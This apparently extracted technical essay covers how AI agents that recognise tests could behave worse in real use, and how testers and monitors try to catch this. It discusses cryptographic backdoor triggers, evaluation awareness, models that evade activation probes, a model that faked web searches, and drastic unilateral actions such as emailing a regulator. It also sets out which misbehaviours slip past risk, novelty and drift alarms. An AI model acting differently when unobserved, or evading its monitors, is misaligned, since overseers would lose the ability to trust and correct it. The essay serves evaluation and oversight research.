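A trigger can be common in use and still evade adaptive testers only if real inputs contain something the testers can't produce. Srivastava uses a *trapdoor one-way function*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. The real system's operator holds the key and can supply a matching pair every time, so δ is 1. A tester without the key has to guess, and for long inputs the chance of a match is negligible.

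This result holds only if the tester can't compute the function in either direction. Otherwise, the tester could pick any second part and compute the first part from it to get a match. Digital signatures should avoid this weakness, because anyone can check a signature but only the holder of the key can create one.

### Do the limits apply to actual models?

These theorems describe the worst model that could exist. Srivastava states that they don't imply typical trained models have such triggers. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to behave well when a prompt plainly signaled an evaluation and differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but it doesn't show that ordinary training tends to do so.

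The cryptographic result applies only if someone builds the trigger into the model and someone supplies matching inputs during real use. This fits sabotage better than it fits an agent that has learned to spot tests. Without cryptography, the adaptive bound is too small to matter for most purposes.

The bound for random testing is the most relevant to ordinary AI agents, but testers can often do better than choosing inputs at random. Someone who suspects that a car handles snow badly can test it in snow. But if an agent has evaluation awareness, testers would have to find inputs that it mistakes for real use, and it may be better at spotting tests than they are at disguising them. Current models already recognize many tests, and OpenAI writes that this awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

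### How much do tests give away?

An agent can act on the difference between tests and real use only as far as its inputs reveal it. Santos-Grueiro's paper on side channels expresses this as a bound:

|risk in tests − risk in use| ≤ B × √(2I).

Here B is the largest possible loss. I is the *mutual information* between the agent's inputs and the regime, which measures how much the inputs reduce uncertainty about whether a run is a test. It is zero if the inputs have the same distribution in both regimes. With equal numbers of tests and real runs, its maximum is 0.69, which means that the inputs always give the answer away. (The paper's appendix derives a bound twice as large, but the smaller one is correct if the same action does equal harm in both regimes.)

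Suppose the inputs reveal no more about whether a run is a test than the file-tidying agent picks up from them. Then I is 0.117, and the bound on the difference in loss rates is √0.234, or 48 percentage points. The actual difference is 5.4 points. The worst agent with the same information would never lose data in runs it takes for tests and always lose data in the others, so its loss rates would differ by 30 points.

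A more direct measure is the total variation distance D between the inputs in tests and in real use. Shift-tolerant conformal methods also need this distance. If losses range from 0 to B, the risks in tests and real use can differ by at most B × D. With equal numbers of tests and real runs, the best possible detector correctly identifies which is which with probability ½ + D/2. To guarantee that the loss rates differ by no more than one percentage point, testers must therefore ensure that no detector is right more than 50.5% of the time.

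Ordinary simulations can often be distinguished from real use. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulated and real conversations with a customer-service agent that manages payment cards. The user wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of the real conversations, but in only 22.4% of the simulated ones. Given equal numbers of each, a rule that labels a conversation simulated when the user writes more than 50 words, and real otherwise, would be right about 83% of the time. Human annotators who judged 50 conversations of each kind were right 77% of the time.

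A detector's success puts a lower bound on D, but D may still be large if the detector fails, because another detector might find a cue it missed. So we can't use the theorem to certify that a set of tests is realistic enough.

### Learning from real use

The most direct remedy is to learn the model from real runs. With 18,445 of them, the company would learn that the agent's loss rate is within one percentage point of 7.4%, but by then the agent would have lost data about 1,365 times. The company must also be able to detect the losses, which may not be noticeable until weeks later, and future use must resemble the recorded use. A model with a single "sorting" state would still average the 2% and 20% loss rates.

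A new version of an agent has no runs from real use yet, so Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real conversations between users and an older OpenAI model. They cut each conversation off after a message from the user, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared the forecast rates with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior.

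On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the predicted direction was correct 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error concerned a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real system, not to changes in what users asked.

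The replays were much harder to recognize as tests than traditional tests were. When GPT-5.2 had to classify transcripts as tests or not, it labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and tools that have changed since the original run. For internal coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses. When the model had no further help, a detector mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5% when the model had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. The detector was then right 50.5%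 of the time, which happens to equal the limit calculated above, but this result is for one detector and covers only the final part of each run.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replays depend on people using the new model much as they used the old one, and that replays, like ordinary tests, are likely to miss very rare failures.

### Making tests harder to recognize

Testers who have no real runs to replay can try to make artificial tests more convincing. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, 2026) did this for Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the tools' responses. At each turn, the auditor drafted four versions of its next action. In each of two rounds, a copy of the model under test criticized the drafts and the auditor revised them. The copy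 then picked the version that looked most like real use.

The model under test compared one audit with one real transcript and picked the one it judged more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. The method raised how often the model picked the audit from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

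For coding tasks, running the model inside the software that real programmers use with it raised the share from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6. Even when the audits began with the first message of a real coding session, a substantial gap remained, and the best share for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 was below 20%.

More realistic audits also test different behavior. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behavior consisted of drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, when the model was shown clear wrongdoing, bluntly ordered to stand down and given no human to turn to. The realistic audits never created that situation, so this behavior disappeared. In those audits, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. A difference in the rate of misbehavior between ordinary and realistic audits therefore doesn't show how much the model's awareness of tests mattered.

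The method also gives the model being tested some influence over the test. The model could hide what it noticed and approve drafts that it still recognized as fake. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

Suppose the file-tidying agent now mistakes one test in ten for real use. The testers would see the more dangerous way of working often enough to study it, but the overall loss rate in their tests would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, still only about half the true rate. They would also need to know which tests the agent mistook for real use.

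### Reading the agent's internal states

Testers might be able to estimate the loss rate in real use with a probe on the agent's activations that detects whether the agent takes a run for a test or for real use. Suppose the loss rate is 2% in tests the agent recognizes as tests and 20% in tests it takes for real use. Even if nobody can see the losses in real use, the probe could show how often the agent recognizes it. If the agent recognizes 30% of those runs as real use and takes the rest for tests, the estimated loss rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%.

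The probe doesn't have to be perfect if the testers know how often it is wrong. If it is right 90% of the time for both kinds of run, it flags 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of real runs. The corrected share is

(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 30%.

Srivastava calculates how many runs from each regime are enough to estimate the risk in this way. Write γ for the denominator above, r for the permitted error and η for the permitted chance of a larger one. The number is

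18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η).

For r = 0.1 and η = 0.05, this is about 15,400 runs with the 90% probe and 247,000 with a probe that is right 60% of the time. If the company can count losses directly in real use, it needs only 185 runs for the same precision. A probe is therefore most useful when losses are discovered late or never.

The theorem also seems to contain a mistake. Its correction for the probe's errors works for the share of runs with an active trigger, but not always for the loss rates. Suppose the trigger is active in 10% of runs, always causes a loss, and is the only cause of losses. With the 90% probe, Srivastava's formula puts the loss rate with an active trigger at 56% instead of 100%.

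Even with correct formulas, the guarantee holds only if the probe is as accurate in real use as it was when the testers calibrated it. The tests must also include enough runs that the agent mistakes for real use, and the agent must act in those runs as it would in real use.

Even when a probe finds no sign that a model can tell tests from real use, the model may still be able to. When Santos-Grueiro trained a Llama model against such a probe, some built-in failures disappeared at moderate training strength but returned at higher strength, possibly because the model had begun to represent the setting in another way. In a Qwen model, no training strength removed the insecure-code failure. These experiments used a few short training sentences repeated many times, so larger training runs may give different results.

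### Monitoring every run

An operator can run the same monitor, with the same logs and warnings, in every test and every real run. The agent then can't use the monitor's presence to tell tests from real use. If the agent works carefully whenever it believes someone is watching, the monitor could keep its loss rate near 2% in real use too.

Constant monitoring only works if being watched is the cue the agent responds to. In the bridge example, it is like putting guardrails on every real bridge, which helps with an agent that looks for guardrails but not with one that has learned to recognize test layouts by their size. The file-tidying agent might respond to neat folder names, or to whether the files seem to belong to a real person. The operator can make monitoring identical in tests and real use without knowing which cue matters, but can't make the users and their files identical.

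### When does a learned monitor still catch a changed policy?

A monitor can misestimate the overall risk and still prevent most losses. When the file-tidying agent thinks a run is real, it always enters the "deleting without backup" state. A monitor learned from tests puts the risk there at 10%, which is half the true figure but still above the 5% threshold. The alarm therefore goes off in each of these runs before the agent loses any data, even though the monitor reported a risk of only 2% during sorting.

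Now suppose that, in runs it takes to be real, the agent makes backups as often as in tests but saves them to the disk it is about to erase, and again loses data 20% of the time. Nine in ten of these losses come after a backup, where the learned chain puts the risk at zero, so the monitor gives no warning of them. The overall loss rates are the same as in the previous case, 2% in tests and 7.4% in use, so an operator can't tell from them whether the monitor will work. Whether it works depends on whether the changed behavior leads through states that the tests had already shown to be risky.

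A monitor can also raise a novelty alarm when it detects a state or transition that never occurred in the recordings. If the abstraction has a separate label for uploading and the recordings contain no uploads, the alarm goes off the first time the agent uploads a file to an unknown server. If the abstraction labels every command "execute", the upload may look like any other command.

Novelty is also common when nothing is wrong. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists changes in an agent's memory, tool versions and workload as things to watch for during operation, and all of them can produce new sequences. The recordings are never complete, even when conditions don't change. Under the *Good-Turing estimate*, the chance that the next step is new is roughly the share of recorded steps whose transition occurred only once. If that is true of 50 out of 5,000 recorded steps, about 1% of future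 steps will be new, and about 40% of 50-step runs will set off the alarm.

**Drift tests.** When the agent skips backups more often, each single run looks familiar, and only the frequencies change. A drift test looks for such changes over many runs. It has to remain valid although operators check it constantly, and common practice ignores this. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a rolling z-test, which keeps checking whether recent scores differ significantly from earlier ones. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another, compared with 3% for a test that allows for constant checking. (If a language model assigns the scores, an alarm may also mean that the scorer has changed and not the agent.)

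Such tests can use the same betting idea as confidence sequences. Suppose the gambler bets that the agent skips more than 20% of backups, with money that grows by a factor of 1.4 after a skipped backup and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 otherwise. At a true rate of 20%, the bet is fair:

0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.

The agent skips 44% of backups in real use (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 100%). At that rate, one dollar typically grows to 1,000 dollars in about 80 runs.

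Nobody knows in advance when a change will come, so a new gambler enters with one dollar before every run. If M is the total money of all gamblers, then after each run

new M = (old M + 1) × factor,

and the test raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000. If nothing changes, the average time until a false alarm is at least 1,000 runs. A false alarm will come eventually, unlike with a confidence sequence, which may never exclude the true value.

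A gambler can detect the change sooner by betting on behavior than by betting on losses. With the best possible stakes, it takes about 50 runs to detect the change in skipped backups and about 160 to detect the rise in losses from 2% to 7.4%, by which time the agent has lost data about a dozen times. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) found a similar advantage in a simulation. Comparing the full mix of actions with the expected mix gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 steps for counting prohibited actions. But the simulation always changed the harmless actions first, which favors the broader comparison.

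Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, extended the method to text and images, where it is hard to know in advance what to bet on. Their program uses the data so far to form a hypothesis about what may have changed, then bets on that hypothesis in the next observation. It compares each observation with the average over a calibration sample from before the change. The guarantee assumes independent observations and is exact only as the calibration sample grows without limit, although 30 examples were enough in their experiments.

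Like a conformal guarantee, this guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples. If the agent really skips 30% of backups, a sample of 30 runs will have a skip rate of 20% or less about one time in six. A gambler who trusts that figure will raise a false alarm after about 250 runs instead of 1,000.

Zhou and colleagues also applied their detectors to clinical notes that an AI system drafted in the 60 days before and after a known update. The detectors that learned what to look for found the change sooner than those with a fixed measure. Many of the doctors said the update had improved the notes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) therefore distinguishes tests for harmful changes from tests for any change, because a harmless change shouldn't set off a costly response.

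When an agent recognizes tests, the choice of calibration sample creates a more basic problem. If the sample comes from tests, the drift test will raise an alarm soon after the agent enters use. The alarm is correct here, but an agent that merely encounters larger folders in real use would also trigger it. If the sample comes from the first weeks of real use, the drift test will find no change, because the agent has been losing data in 7.4% of runs from the beginning.

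The table compares the three kinds of alarm for different changes in behavior. It assumes that the monitor and the drift test both learned from tests what is normal.

| What the agent does in runs it takes for real | Risk alarm | Novelty alarm | Drift test on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips every backup | Goes off before the loss | Silent | Goes off after about 80 real runs |
| Uploads files, with a separate label for uploads | Silent | Goes off at the first upload | Goes off after repeated uploads |
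| Uploads files, with the same label as other commands | Silent | Silent unless the order of labels is new | Goes off only if the mix of labels changes |
| Puts backups on the disk it then erases | Silent for nine in ten losses | Silent | Silent |

The misplaced backups set off none of the three alarms because they have the same label as good ones and occur at the usual rate. The operator could detect them by betting on the losses themselves, but only after about a dozen losses. Adding the backup's location to the state would allow an earlier warning, but someone would have to suspect the problem first, and the monitor would need recordings that show how risky such a backup is.
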